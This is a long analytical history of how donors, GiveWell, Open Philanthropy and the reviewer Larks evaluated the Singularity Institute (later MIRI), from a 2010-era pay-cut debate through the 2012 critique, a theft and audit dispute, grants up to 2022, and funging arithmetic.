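Here *h* is the working hours he would have lost in a year, *v* is the value of each hour, *q* is the probability that the cut would have made him leave, and *L* is the Institute's loss if he did. Nobody in the exchange used this formula, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

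A $20,000 cut would have left Yudkowsky with $64,000, a little more than the $60,000 that Vassar was earning by early 2011. The calculation here assumes that Yudkowsky worked 2,500 hours a year, or about 50 a week. The Institute had reported 40 hours a week on its 2009 return, and one commenter recalled hearing 60. If his work was worth exactly the $84,000 it cost, each hour was worth $33.60, and the cut would have broken even if it reduced his work by about 595 hours a year. If his work was worth ten times as much, the cut would have broken even at about 60 hours.

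| Value of a year's work | Break-even if he stays (hours lost per year) | Break-even if he loses no hours (chance of leaving) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $84,000 (its cost) | 595 | 100% |
| $252,000 (three times its cost) | 198 | 11% |
| $840,000 (ten times its cost) | 60 | 2.6% |

In the last column, *L* is the value of one year of his work minus the $64,000 that the Institute would no longer have to pay him. The first row shows 100% because, if his work was worth only what it cost, the Institute couldn't lose by trying the pay cut. If he left, it could spend the full $84,000 on something equally good.

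V_V has much the stronger case on the first row. A $20,000 cut would do harm only if it took almost 12 hours of work a week from Yudkowsky, and it is hard to see how errands and cooking could take up that much time. Yudkowsky's case is almost as strong on the last row, where the cut would do harm if he lost a little over an hour of work a week, or if there was a 3% chance that he would quit. He thought his work was worth far more than ten times his salary, so he regarded the saving as foolish.

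The formula treats every hour as equally valuable, an assumption that could favor either side. In the January 2010 video, Yudkowsky described working on AI safety for two sessions of two or three hours and then needing the next day off. He also suspected that he sometimes rested too little, because he was much more productive after a forced break of a few days. If energy limited his work more than time did, he might have done extra chores on his days off with little effect on his research, or the chores might have cut into the rest he needed. Only he could have judged which was true, and he had a personal stake in the answer.

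But the formula assumes that the Institute would have spent the $20,000 well. The money could have covered more than half of a salary like Salamon's $36,000. However, the Institute had no immediate plans for more funding, so the money might have gone into its reserves. Any doubt this raises about the case for a pay cut also applies to a $20,000 donation.

The value of the work affects the result far more than any of these adjustments, and it was what donors were trying to find out. According to GiveWell's notes, Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality at the time. A donor would have had to judge how much those books could reduce the risk from AI, perhaps by attracting able people to the problem, and tax returns and programmers' salaries could not help with that. The cut would have saved only about $20,000 of the Institute's $500,000 budget, so someone who doubted that the Institute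 could reduce the risk at all had little reason to care about it.

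## GiveWell's 2012 critique and the Institute's reply

In May 2012 Karnofsky published the assessment that GiveWell's readers had been asking for, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it only on LessWrong, because he thought everyone interested would see it there. By then the Institute fell within GiveWell's scope, because its GiveWell Labs programme could consider a charity in any field. Karnofsky explained that GiveWell still didn't plan to recommend the Institute. Speaking for himself, he also advised donors that withholding money would probably help the Institute's mission more than giving.

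Since the Institute had no tried and repeated activity to assess, Karnofsky put heavy weight on the general competence of its staff. He knew this could look personal, and he used only information the Institute had made public. He also warned donors that when they imagine a new project, they tend to think of organisations they have heard of, which are mostly successful.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director since November 2011, read a draft of the critique. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the Institute's favour. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies approved by the executive director or a majority of the board, to encourage the Institute to pick its best arguments. Muehlhauser answered point by point that July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*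 (2012).

### Arguments and endorsements

Karnofsky raised three technical objections. He argued that an AI built to pursue carefully chosen goals would still probably cause a catastrophe, and that the Institute's predictions depended on an unlikely scenario. He also argued that the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI that recommends actions without taking them, as Google Maps recommends routes. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that only gives advice has hidden dangers too, and that making one safe would take the same experts as making other kinds of AI safe.

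Karnofsky also treated the quality of the Institute's arguments as evidence about its staff. Raising awareness of AI risk was one of the Institute's main goals, and he had read a very large share of its writing without finding a clear response to any of his objections. Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments were often vague, and quoted a writer who had tried to summarise one of Yudkowsky's debates and ended up "with very little". But he said that clear writing took time, money and capable researchers willing to accept nonprofit salaries and give up academic careers.

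Yudkowsky thought the complaint lacked perspective, because each critic had a different solution they thought obvious. He pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed AI risk for three and a half pages without mentioning advice-only AI. This is a fair defence against the charge of missing one objection, but a weaker defence of an organisation that had published for over a decade without making clear which positions it would defend.

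Karnofsky next considered whether impressive people endorsed the Institute. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He had heard both speak at the Singularity Summit and had the impression that they disagreed with the Institute's specific views. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think transparency and strong institutions would keep AI safe. Karnofsky suspected they supported the Institute for other reasons, such as the conference, and said clear public statements from them would shift his view somewhat.

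Muehlhauser accepted that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it hadn't tried very hard to get them. If so, the lack of endorsements was only weak evidence that experts had considered the arguments and rejected them. He thought the textbook's discussion of the Institute's work counted for more than a celebrity's support.

### Feedback and claims of rationality

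Karnofsky believed that nonprofits often fail because they get no feedback when they are failing. As in 2011, he wanted the Institute to test itself, for example by developing a harmless product that people would pay for. He welcomed the strategic plan and monthly updates it had recently published, but he still saw no clear goals by which outsiders could measure it, only basic ones, such as designing a new website, and vague ones, such as publishing more papers.

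Muehlhauser replied that commercial products would distract from the mission, and that forecasts about the next 30 years can't give quick feedback. But he weakened his defence by mentioning the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that worked on the same kind of question and had many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards. Evidently an organisation in this field could submit its work to outside judges, even if the judges couldn't say whether it would prevent a catastrophe.

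Karnofsky also had the impression that the Institute's staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences and enjoyed them, but he didn't think they proved their author's rationality, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that the essayist could play. He thought the best evidence of rationality would be objectively impressive achievements, or the accumulation of wealth and power. He worried that people who overrated their own rationality would blame their critics' reasoning whenever their own arguments failed to persuade.

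Muehlhauser cited research in which rationality only weakly predicted success in life, and joked that inheriting a billion dollars was more reliable. Karnofsky answered in the comments that he considered rationality a strong predictor among people as privileged as most of the Institute's supporters. Muehlhauser replied that the studies had examined privileged Westerners. A commenter suggested that the tests in such studies mostly measure how well people avoid textbook errors, which matter less in practice than failing to do obvious useful things.

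The commenter's distinction fits the Institute well. Muehlhauser admitted that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about developing the organisation. A donor could see this as a problem without settling what rationality predicts in general.

### What the staff spent their time on

The Institute aimed to build a safe AI, or to develop theory that would help others build one. Yet Karnofsky saw its core staff spending more of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and saw Yudkowsky writing books for a popular audience. The Institute also seemed to publish little for the size of its staff.

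Muehlhauser said a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about AI risk. Until recently the Institute could find neither, so it had concentrated on attracting people and money through LessWrong, its conference and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. One commenter asked how donors could know that the Institute wouldn't keep doing this forever without real progress. Muehlhauser pointed to technical papers he had planned and said he had been pushing for a list of open mathematical problems since he joined.

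Karnofsky replied that the defence raised the standard the Institute had to meet. If the Institute had a narrow task, such as working out how to specify safe goals for an AI, donors could compare it with others doing the same work and check whether it delivered. If its task was to reduce AI risk by whatever means seemed best, donors could check much less and had to rely on the staff being exceptional. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the fan fiction and the conference, but didn't think they showed that the staff were exceptional.

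### Whether the reforms needed more money

Before writing his full reply, Muehlhauser listed recent changes in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He and Helm had both joined in September 2011, so he used that month as the dividing line. Some of the entries bear directly on what a donor would want to know:

| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
| --- | --- |
| No strategic plan | A plan approved by the board |
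| Very little communication about the work | Monthly progress reports and three question-and-answer sessions |
| Almost no detailed tracking of what major projects cost | Detailed tracking where possible, with a summary for the board |
| Accountant's recommendations ignored | Work under way with the accountant, and a search for a bookkeeper |
| Very few peer-reviewed publications | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |

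He said the list showed only that the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". He also credited Willey with earlier improvements, including monthly board meetings from February 2010 and monthly financial reports from that December.

Muehlhauser had begun as an intern in April 2011, the month Reinhart posted his first draft. He wrote that the Institute "wasn't pretty" from the inside and that he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. Reinhart judged from the tax returns that the Institute's spending was highly efficient, at a time when, by Muehlhauser's account, it barely tracked what its major projects cost. Reinhart hadn't misread the returns, but they gave only yearly totals, which couldn't show how well the Institute was managed.

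Yudkowsky commented that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than the Institute had received in previous years. Muehlhauser gave the most detailed rebuttal, pointing out that the donor database, the strategic plan, the progress reports and the closer watch on the bank accounts had cost very little. Writing the list of research problems had taken him 16 hours. Better bookkeeping and a new website cost more, but still less than some of the Institute's past expenses, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows.

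Yudkowsky answered that the money had paid for Willey, Muehlhauser and Helm, and for trying things until something worked. Muehlhauser wasn't persuaded, because many of the changes came straight out of *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies* and hadn't required any of the three. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that the barrier to many of these changes was "a gap in general rationality," not money.

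Yudkowsky then made a narrower claim that is much easier to defend. He said he had known that he couldn't run the organisation himself, and the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either, but donations had kept it alive long enough to find Muehlhauser and to pay him before anyone knew that he would become executive director. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky had read the same beginners' guide in 2000, while founding the Institute, so it probably had the advice but nobody who would act on it.

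Another commenter, who had watched several charities take years to make equally simple changes, thought the Institute was quite normal. The commenter may be right, but a donor in 2005 or 2008 couldn't have known whether a gift would give the Institute time to find a good manager or keep a bad one in the job longer.

### The theft and the missing audit

Karnofsky noted that the $118,803 that thieves stole in 2009 equaled 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. He considered the theft a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both, and objected that he had seen no satisfactory official statement of what had happened and how the case stood.

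Muehlhauser supplied some of this in July. Two former employees had taken the money. Earlier that year the Institute had won stipulated judgments (court judgments on terms the parties have agreed) that required both to repay everything. By then it had recovered several thousand dollars. Even $10,000 would have been about 8% of the loss, so donors had good reason to treat most of the money as gone.

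He didn't say what happened to the criminal charges that the Institute had pressed. A reader of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012), a separate LessWrong thread about the criticisms of the organisation, guessed that the criminal case had failed. The guess is plausible because parties normally use stipulated judgments to settle civil claims, but a civil settlement doesn't rule out a conviction.

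The Institute had since merged its bank accounts to have fewer to watch. At least three staff members checked them regularly, as did a treasurer who was neither on the staff nor on the board. A commenter on Karnofsky's post suggested requiring two people to approve any payment above $5,000 or $10,000, which can prevent a theft, whereas checking accounts only limits how long it goes on. Paying someone to handle the finances hadn't been enough. Another commenter recalled that the Institute had shared a chief financial officer with two other nonprofits, at a cost of around $33,000 a year, and that people had informally expected her to notice thefts like this.

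After Muehlhauser's reply appeared, a reader named Robert Lumley described the theft to a friend who was studying accounting and finance. The friend immediately asked whether an outside accountant audited the Institute's statements, and they searched but found no sign of an audit. The friend said he would never give to an organisation without one and advised Lumley not to give either. Lumley passed this on as a suggestion for the Institute, and later added, at Muehlhauser's request, that he wasn't necessarily endorsing his friend's advice.

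Muehlhauser answered that the Institute's books weren't yet in good enough order for an accountant to audit them. He had interviewed one bookkeeper and was arranging to interview two more. An outside accountant already prepared the Institute's Form 990, but an audit is a much bigger job, in which an independent accountant tests the records and gives an opinion on whether the financial statements are fair. He believed that many or most charities of the Institute's size went without an audit because of the expense, though he had no statistics.

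He then offered to let donors earmark gifts for an audit, and promised to make sure personally that the money paid first for a bookkeeper and then for the audit. A gift for the audit would have made more difference than one for the bookkeeper, which would mostly have freed money for other uses because the Institute was already trying to hire one. Neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky gave a price, so donors couldn't tell how large a gift was needed.

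Lumley's friend had also suggested that a big accounting firm might do the work for free and deduct the value from its taxes. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can deduct the value of services donated to a nonprofit. Another reader looked up Deloitte and found that it did free work only when its own staff requested it, for charities that already had a tie to the firm. Someone with connections at Deloitte offered to help. Muehlhauser said free accounting was already around number 27 on his urgent to-do list.

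Yudkowsky defended the lack of an audit by saying that "the IRS standard" was to start audits once donations reached $2 million a year, which the Institute's hadn't. The IRS has no such standard. *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* states that the IRS does not require an audit with Form 990. Muehlhauser corrected the point, explaining that the threshold came from California.

He was right. According to the California Registry of Charitable Trusts' *Audit Requirements under the Nonprofit Integrity Act*, charities with at least $2 million in gross revenue have had to obtain an independent audit since 2005. They must also appoint an audit committee that includes no staff and let the public inspect the audited statements. Gross revenue for this purpose includes conference fees as well as donations, but excludes some government grants. The Institute's income in the year before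 Karnofsky's 2011 interview was at most $700,000, far below the threshold.

Yudkowsky also said that the Institute had recently passed an IRS audit. Muehlhauser corrected this too, saying that the audit covered 2010 and was still in progress. In any case, the IRS audits charities to check whether they have followed tax law, not whether their accounts are reliable.

The friend's rule would exclude most small charities, including many honest ones, and California doesn't require them to be audited. But the Institute had recently lost a fifth of a year's budget to its own employees, and its director admitted that its books weren't ready for an auditor, so a donor could reasonably have expected more of it than the law required.

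### The cost of reporting a theft

Muehlhauser thought donors would probably punish the Institute for being honest about the theft it had suffered. He knew of a charity that had suffered a larger theft and told nobody, because its managers expected donors to penalise them for the loss and give them no credit for reporting it. Another commenter compared this to companies that hide computer break-ins. When most victims keep quiet, the few that report look unusually careless, and their treatment discourages others from reporting.

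Someone who knew about the board's discussions replied that its members had expected the punishment and reported the theft anyway. They didn't want secrets that others could expose, and they felt they owed donors honesty. They had also learned that a typical embezzler steals from several nonprofits before one accepts the embarrassment of prosecuting. Prosecuting therefore benefits the public but hurts the charity that does it.

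The Institute had less choice about reporting the theft than this exchange suggests, because leaving a loss of that size off Form 990 would have made the return false. It had more choice about how much to explain. One commenter suspected that the partial explanation had caused some of the damage, since outsiders had to guess what had happened and what the Institute had changed. Karnofsky was still asking for an official account more than two years after Vassar's email to supporters.

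Donors can't ignore a reported theft, though. Suppose that 10 in every 100 small charities suffer a large theft and half of those 10 report it. Of the 95 that report nothing, 5 are hiding one. A donor then knows that a charity that reported a theft has failed once, while a silent charity has only a 1 in 19 chance of having done so. It is reasonable to rate the reporting charity lower, but a donor who also considers what it has done since may find that most of the difference disappears. The silent charities that did lose money have not had outsiders asking about their financial controls.

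Muehlhauser's worry extended to everything the Institute told its supporters, and he described two models of how they might react. In the first, detailed explanations help because they convince donors that the charity can turn money into something they value. In the second, people give out of goodwill, which can't grow much once they have accepted the mission. Each further statement may give them something to disagree with, so a charity that explains itself at length slowly loses donors, while one that repeats a few points in a newsletter does not. He feared the second model was closer to the truth.

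Readers' comments were mixed. One reader gave $3,000 in response to the Institute's reply, and another added $1,100. A third said that a single bad argument in Yudkowsky's separate response to Karnofsky had lowered his opinion of the whole organisation. Another warned that comments were a poor measure of readers' opinions, because his own sounded negative even when the explanations had encouraged him.

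If a charity believed the second model, it would raise more money by disclosing less. One commenter thought this would be hypocritical for an organisation that also wanted to improve how the public reasons. The effect on donors would be worse, because they would be choosing among charities that had learned to withhold information.

### Giving elsewhere, or waiting

Karnofsky suggested that donors who cared about existential risk should put their money in a donor-advised fund and announce that they meant it for this cause. This would give both the Institute and anyone thinking of starting a rival a reason to do better. But he thought the case for the Institute having some money was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did. In the separate thread, one reader said that the criticisms only summarised what most LessWrong members already thought, and two others said that the post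 had persuaded them.

Muehlhauser objected that the charity running a donor-advised fund could legally overrule the donor. Karnofsky answered that large providers such as Vanguard and Fidelity were unlikely to do so, and Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed. Muehlhauser's better argument was that reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it, because it already had supporters, staff and experience with an unusually difficult subject. The timing of the reforms supports his case, since they began under people whom donors were already paying, months before Karnofsky advised anyone to withhold money.

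The two men also disagreed about what to compare the Institute with. Muehlhauser believed that AI was the most important existential risk, so he only needed to show that the Institute was among the best organisations working on it. Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations. He didn't accept that a cause could be important enough to justify funding a weak organisation when no better one was available. Neither relied on the argument that the stakes justify a gift even at a tiny chance of success, and Muehlhauser maintained that the chance wasn't tiny.

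Wei Dai, a LessWrong member whom Karnofsky had quoted on how often supposedly secure cryptography turns out to be flawed, asked him what an organisation would have to achieve to meet his standard. He also asked how likely such an organisation was to appear within five or ten years if many of the Institute's donors put their money into donor-advised funds. Muehlhauser wanted to know too. Money in such a fund does nothing for the cause until the donor finds somewhere better to send it. Within a few years, Karnofsky had changed his mind on several points and was helping to direct grants to the Institute under its new name.

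## Yearly reviews and large grants, 2016–2022

Until 2012, most of the people who judged the Singularity Institute in public were unpaid readers of blogs and forums. From 2016, much of the judging was done by Open Philanthropy, a large funder with its own investigators and technical advisers, and by a single pseudonymous forum member who read the field's papers every year. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell Labs, and Karnofsky was its executive director in 2016. By mid-2022 Open Philanthropy had recommended more than $14.7 million for MIRI, although Karnofsky had advised donors in 2012 that withholding money would probably do more good than donating.

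### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) summarised how his views had changed on AI risk, the effective altruism movement, and projects that get little feedback. A longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), gave the details. In 2012 he had assumed that every important subject has its own community of experts. Hardly any experts endorsed MIRI, so he supposed that they had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

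Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013. Friends in machine learning told him about colleagues who had no interest in the subject, or feared looking unserious, but had no definite reason to dismiss it. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky thought had a very similar message to MIRI's. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Nobody in the field seemed to use Karnofsky's own argument about AI that only gives advice. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

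His opinion of the people around MIRI also improved. He found that its key staff rarely used arguments from tiny probabilities, the subject of his dispute with Beckstead in 2010, and generally expected to show that their main scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%. He had once wanted to imitate people with impressive achievements, but by 2016 he thought such people were often too busy to consider questions like AI risk carefully.

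His view of feedback changed more gradually, as he read about the history of philanthropy and science and found more successes without it than he expected. Bell Labs and DARPA, for example, had produced great value with little competition or accountability. He still preferred charities with good feedback and thought people with little time could sensibly keep giving to GiveWell's top charities.

MIRI had done badly on all of these tests in 2012, so relaxing them helped its case a lot. The change about experts has the best support, because silence from people who have never examined an argument is weak evidence against it. The historical case is weaker because it rests on Karnofsky's impression rather than a count. He allowed for successes being easier to find than failures, but admitted that he had kept poor records of his reading.

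He also considered whether new friends had influenced him and thought they had played a relatively minor part. One of his housemates was Beckstead, who now worked for Open Philanthropy and led its investigation of MIRI.

### The first grant to MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy published a long explanation of its first grant to MIRI, for $500,000, because it and others had found MIRI so hard to assess. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, so that the reviewers could judge what another hire might contribute. All five results belonged to Agent Foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on how a reliable reasoning system should work. Four dealt with how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

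Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four papers so that two advisers read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the whole team then met for a day to compare impressions.

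The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from one paper that a reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for making AI safe. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has driven most AI progress since 2016, so this doubt looks more serious now.

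MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that prediction was right, the poor ratings were weak evidence about its progress. But a group doing mediocre work could make the same prediction, and the funder saw no compelling alternative to asking people who knew the mathematics.

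The funder had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It thought somebody could make a case for any sum between nothing and that amount, and it chose the figure that best signalled its attitude. Several of its reasons for giving had little to do with the five results:

- Few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it.
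- MIRI might draw more researchers into a neglected field.
- It had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, and most of those involved thought it deserved some support for that.
- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off AI safety. A donor who saw the headline without reading the explanation could easily mistake the grant for praise of the research.

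MIRI (2016) called the award its largest grant to date, and said it was assuming continued support from other donors in its plans to double the research team again. Its fundraiser that year raised $589,248 from 251 donors, more than Open Philanthropy had given.

### Larger grants and shorter explanations

Later grants grew quickly:

| Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI | Amount | Main public reason for the size |
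| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $500,000 | Five results reviewed, with strong reservations |
| 2017, over three years | $3,750,000 | One very positive new review |
| 2019, over two years | $2,652,500 | Committee members' votes |
| 2020, over two years | $7,703,750 | Committee members' votes |

With another $150,000 for a project to retrain people in AI safety, the total comes to $14,756,250.

The 2017 increase came sooner than the funder had expected. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), it largely followed a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. The funder had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic. Logical induction was the one result that no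 outsider had reviewed in 2016, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality.

The funder was still sceptical on balance because of the other advisers' opinions, but it now had better grounds for thinking that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI expected to spend most of the money on salaries. The funder gave no opinion on how high those salaries should be.

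From 2019 a committee of staff and outside advisers set the size of the grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from the organisations, discussed how much more money each organisation could use, and then each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. The funder averaged the proposals instead of seeking a majority, to leave room for individual judgement, so a grant didn't show that most members wanted to make it. If one member of a five-person committee proposed $10 million for an organisation and the other four proposed nothing, it would get $2 million.

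Open Philanthropy admitted that it had struggled to understand these grantees well enough to oversee them properly, and that individual donors sometimes believed it had investigated them more deeply than it had. This was a useful warning for anyone who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did.

For the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy explained only that it saw the pros and cons much as it had before and that the committee had set the figure. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. That yearly amount was almost nine times the 2016 grant. The fullest public assessment of MIRI's research was still the one from 2016, and MIRI had kept most of its newer work private since late 2018. In September 2016, Open Philanthropy had also ended its default of publishing detailed explanations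 of its grants.

### Disclosing personal ties

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. This was about twice what MIRI received in total up to mid-2022. Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years.

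At the end of the announcement, the funder disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The funder had identified OpenAI and the AI company DeepMind as the most suitable partners largely because of its technical advisers' views, so people with a stake in the choice may have influenced it.

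None of this shows that the grant was a mistake. Few people understood the subject in 2017, and many of those who did knew each other. But donors often treat a large grant as an independent opinion, and these ties made it less independent. Donors could learn about the ties only because the funder chose to disclose them.

That August Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones, but kept a few, including the one about OpenAI. It argued that some public disclosures had intruded unnecessarily on people's privacy. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* still requires investigators to tell decision-makers about relevant relationships before they approve a grant. Open Philanthropy argued that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities.

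Internal disclosure can protect the funder's decisions if the decision-makers are less conflicted than the investigator. It doesn't help outside donors judge how much weight to give the grant. The policy came less than a year after Open Philanthropy cut back its explanations of individual grants, so donors lost much of the reasoning behind grants, as well as information about possible bias, at nearly the same time.

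### Larks's yearly reviews

The 2016 explanation of the MIRI grant originally included a section on personal ties. One critic of the explanation was Larks, who wrote annual reviews of AI-safety organisations covering 2016 to 2021. The reviews appeared on the EA Forum, and the last four were also on LessWrong. Larks saw the role as similar to GiveWell's, or to that of an analyst who advises investors.

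He read the papers each organisation produced during the year and judged how useful they were, and whether somebody with no interest in AI safety would have written them anyway. He then compared the output with the budget to estimate roughly what the organisation achieved for its money. In 2016, for instance, he compared papers from MIRI, which spent about $1.75 million, with papers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which spent about $1.4 million. He was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, but thought that nobody else would do MIRI's. He decided to give to both, giving somewhat more to MIRI.

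He also estimated how urgently each organisation needed money. By 2018 he was using a simple formula:

*years of reserves* = (*cash* + *grants*) / (*next year's budget* − *funding already committed for each year*)

An organisation with $3 million in cash and grants, an annual budget of $2.5 million and $500,000 a year in committed funding would have a year and a half of reserves. Larks thought one year was usually plenty. Reinhart had urged the Institute to save more, but Larks worried that a charity with large reserves no longer had to convince donors of its value.

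The method had limits. Larks sometimes admitted that he hadn't followed the mathematics. He mostly left out conferences and public outreach because he couldn't tell who deserved credit for their effects. New organisations also did badly, which he thought was right because their early money should come from people who knew them well. But he did compare organisations with one another, and he complained that Open Philanthropy's report on MIRI had not done so. He wrote his final choices in a simple cipher so that readers could make their own before seeing his.

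Larks disagreed with Open Philanthropy about reviewing the work of newer staff. He pointed out that a growing sideline can hide a company's weak core business, and that new researchers' good work might likewise hide a decline among the founders. Both concerns are reasonable. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what more money would buy, and the newest staff are the better guide to that. Larks wanted to know whether the whole organisation was worth its cost.

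### Research that nobody outside can read

Unpublished work was a problem for Larks's method from the start. In 2016 he advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge to publish something, because it had no research online for him to evaluate. In 2017 he gave MIRI little credit for results it had posted on a specialist forum but not written up as papers.

MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep most results private was harder to judge. Larks didn't want to push researchers into publishing something dangerous to win donations. But he noticed that an organisation might also stay silent because it had produced nothing worth publishing, enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets, or was doing something wrong. If donors accepted secrecy as an excuse, they would be easy to cheat.

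Larks suggested that large donors might read MIRI's private work and vouch for it to smaller ones. Open Philanthropy was the natural candidate, but it never publicly claimed to have done this, and in 2019 it warned donors against overestimating its investigations. Larks stopped giving to MIRI in 2018, after many years of support. He wrote that he couldn't donate in good faith without more disclosure, and noted that MIRI already had large reserves and one of the biggest budgets in the field.

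Larks was judging what a donor could know about MIRI's private research, which might have been excellent. One LessWrong reader replied that he wasn't worried about abuse and expected MIRI's researchers to be working much as they had before. That is a reasonable view for somebody who knew and trusted the staff, but Larks was writing for people who didn't.

### From strict rules to a blanket warning

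Larks took a strict view of conflicts of interest in his 2016 review. He found Open Philanthropy's section on personal ties painful to read, and thought that analysts shouldn't live with the people they assess or date those people's colleagues. He also objected that MIRI was paying Yudkowsky to write for Arbital, a website company in which Yudkowsky held a significant share. He gave little weight to an FHI researcher's decision to donate to MIRI, because the researcher couldn't properly have given to his own employer instead. He disclosed that he had been an intern at the Singularity Institute and had applied for a job at FHI.

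By 2021 he had many conflicts of interest, and another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing all of them individually. He told readers to assume he might have a conflict with any organisation in the review.

This was more candid than saying nothing, but hard to use. A reader who knows that a reviewer used to work for MIRI can discount his praise of MIRI, but a reader given a warning about everybody can't tell which judgements to discount or by how much. Still, Larks named the papers and said what he thought of each, which a bare grant announcement doesn't do, so a sceptical reader could look one up and disagree.

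### Why Larks stopped

Larks announced in 2022 that he intended to stop, and invited others to take over. The reviews took a lot of time, he had many conflicts of interest, and he no longer needed them to stay involved in the community. He also thought large donors had left small ones with little to do. By his account, a small donor could give to one of these:

- a large organisation that the big funders support, in which case the gift would free almost the same amount of their money and the donor could "probably just support any";
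- a large organisation that the big funders have rejected, in which case the donor is probably wrong;
- a small organisation that the big funders haven't heard of, in which case a review like his probably couldn't help either.

The big funders he named were Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that financed a large charitable fund until the company collapsed that November. One reader replied that the reviews could still be valuable if the funders read them and changed their minds. Another thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever because people were making more decisions in the field. These replies make sense because a review that persuades a funder to move 1% of a $10 million grant redirects $100,000, more than most other readers could give.

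### How funging works

Larks's first case depends on funging, in which one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same organisation and more elsewhere. Suppose a large funder tops up an organisation's budget nine times in ten, and a small donor gives it $1,000. Nine times in ten, the funder gives $1,000 less and the organisation's total is unchanged. One time in ten, the organisation has $1,000 more. On average, the gift adds $100 to the organisation's budget and frees $900 for the funder's next choice.

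The table below shows how much the value of the $1,000 gift depends on the donor's choice. Each value is the amount that would do equal good if given directly to the funder's next choice.

| Chance that the funder tops up | Chosen organisation is twice as good as the next choice | Chosen organisation is half as good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $1,100 | $950 |
| 50% | $1,500 | $750 |
| 0% | $2,000 | $500 |

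Larks was right that at 90% the donor might as well support any of the organisations. An excellent choice is worth only $150 more than a poor one, which is hardly enough to justify a weekend of reading papers. The gift still does about as much good as the funder's next grant, so a small donor's impact depends mainly on what that grant would be. If it would go to another AI-safety group, the donor has helped the cause, but if it would go to farm animal welfare, which Open Philanthropy also funds, a donor who cares only about AI risk has mostly funded something else.

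The 90% figure is an assumption, and it doesn't fit MIRI's early grants well. In 2016 Open Philanthropy picked a sum to signal its attitude and deliberately left a funding gap, so a $1,000 gift to MIRI probably raised its budget by the full $1,000. From 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to pay about half of the budget. If it had followed that rule exactly, and MIRI had spent everything it raised, another $1,000 from outside donors would have brought in $1,000 more from Open Philanthropy, the opposite of funging. This practice meant that outside donors still mattered, but Larks disliked it because it made charities do more fundraising and donors do more research on charities, and could leave good projects short of money.

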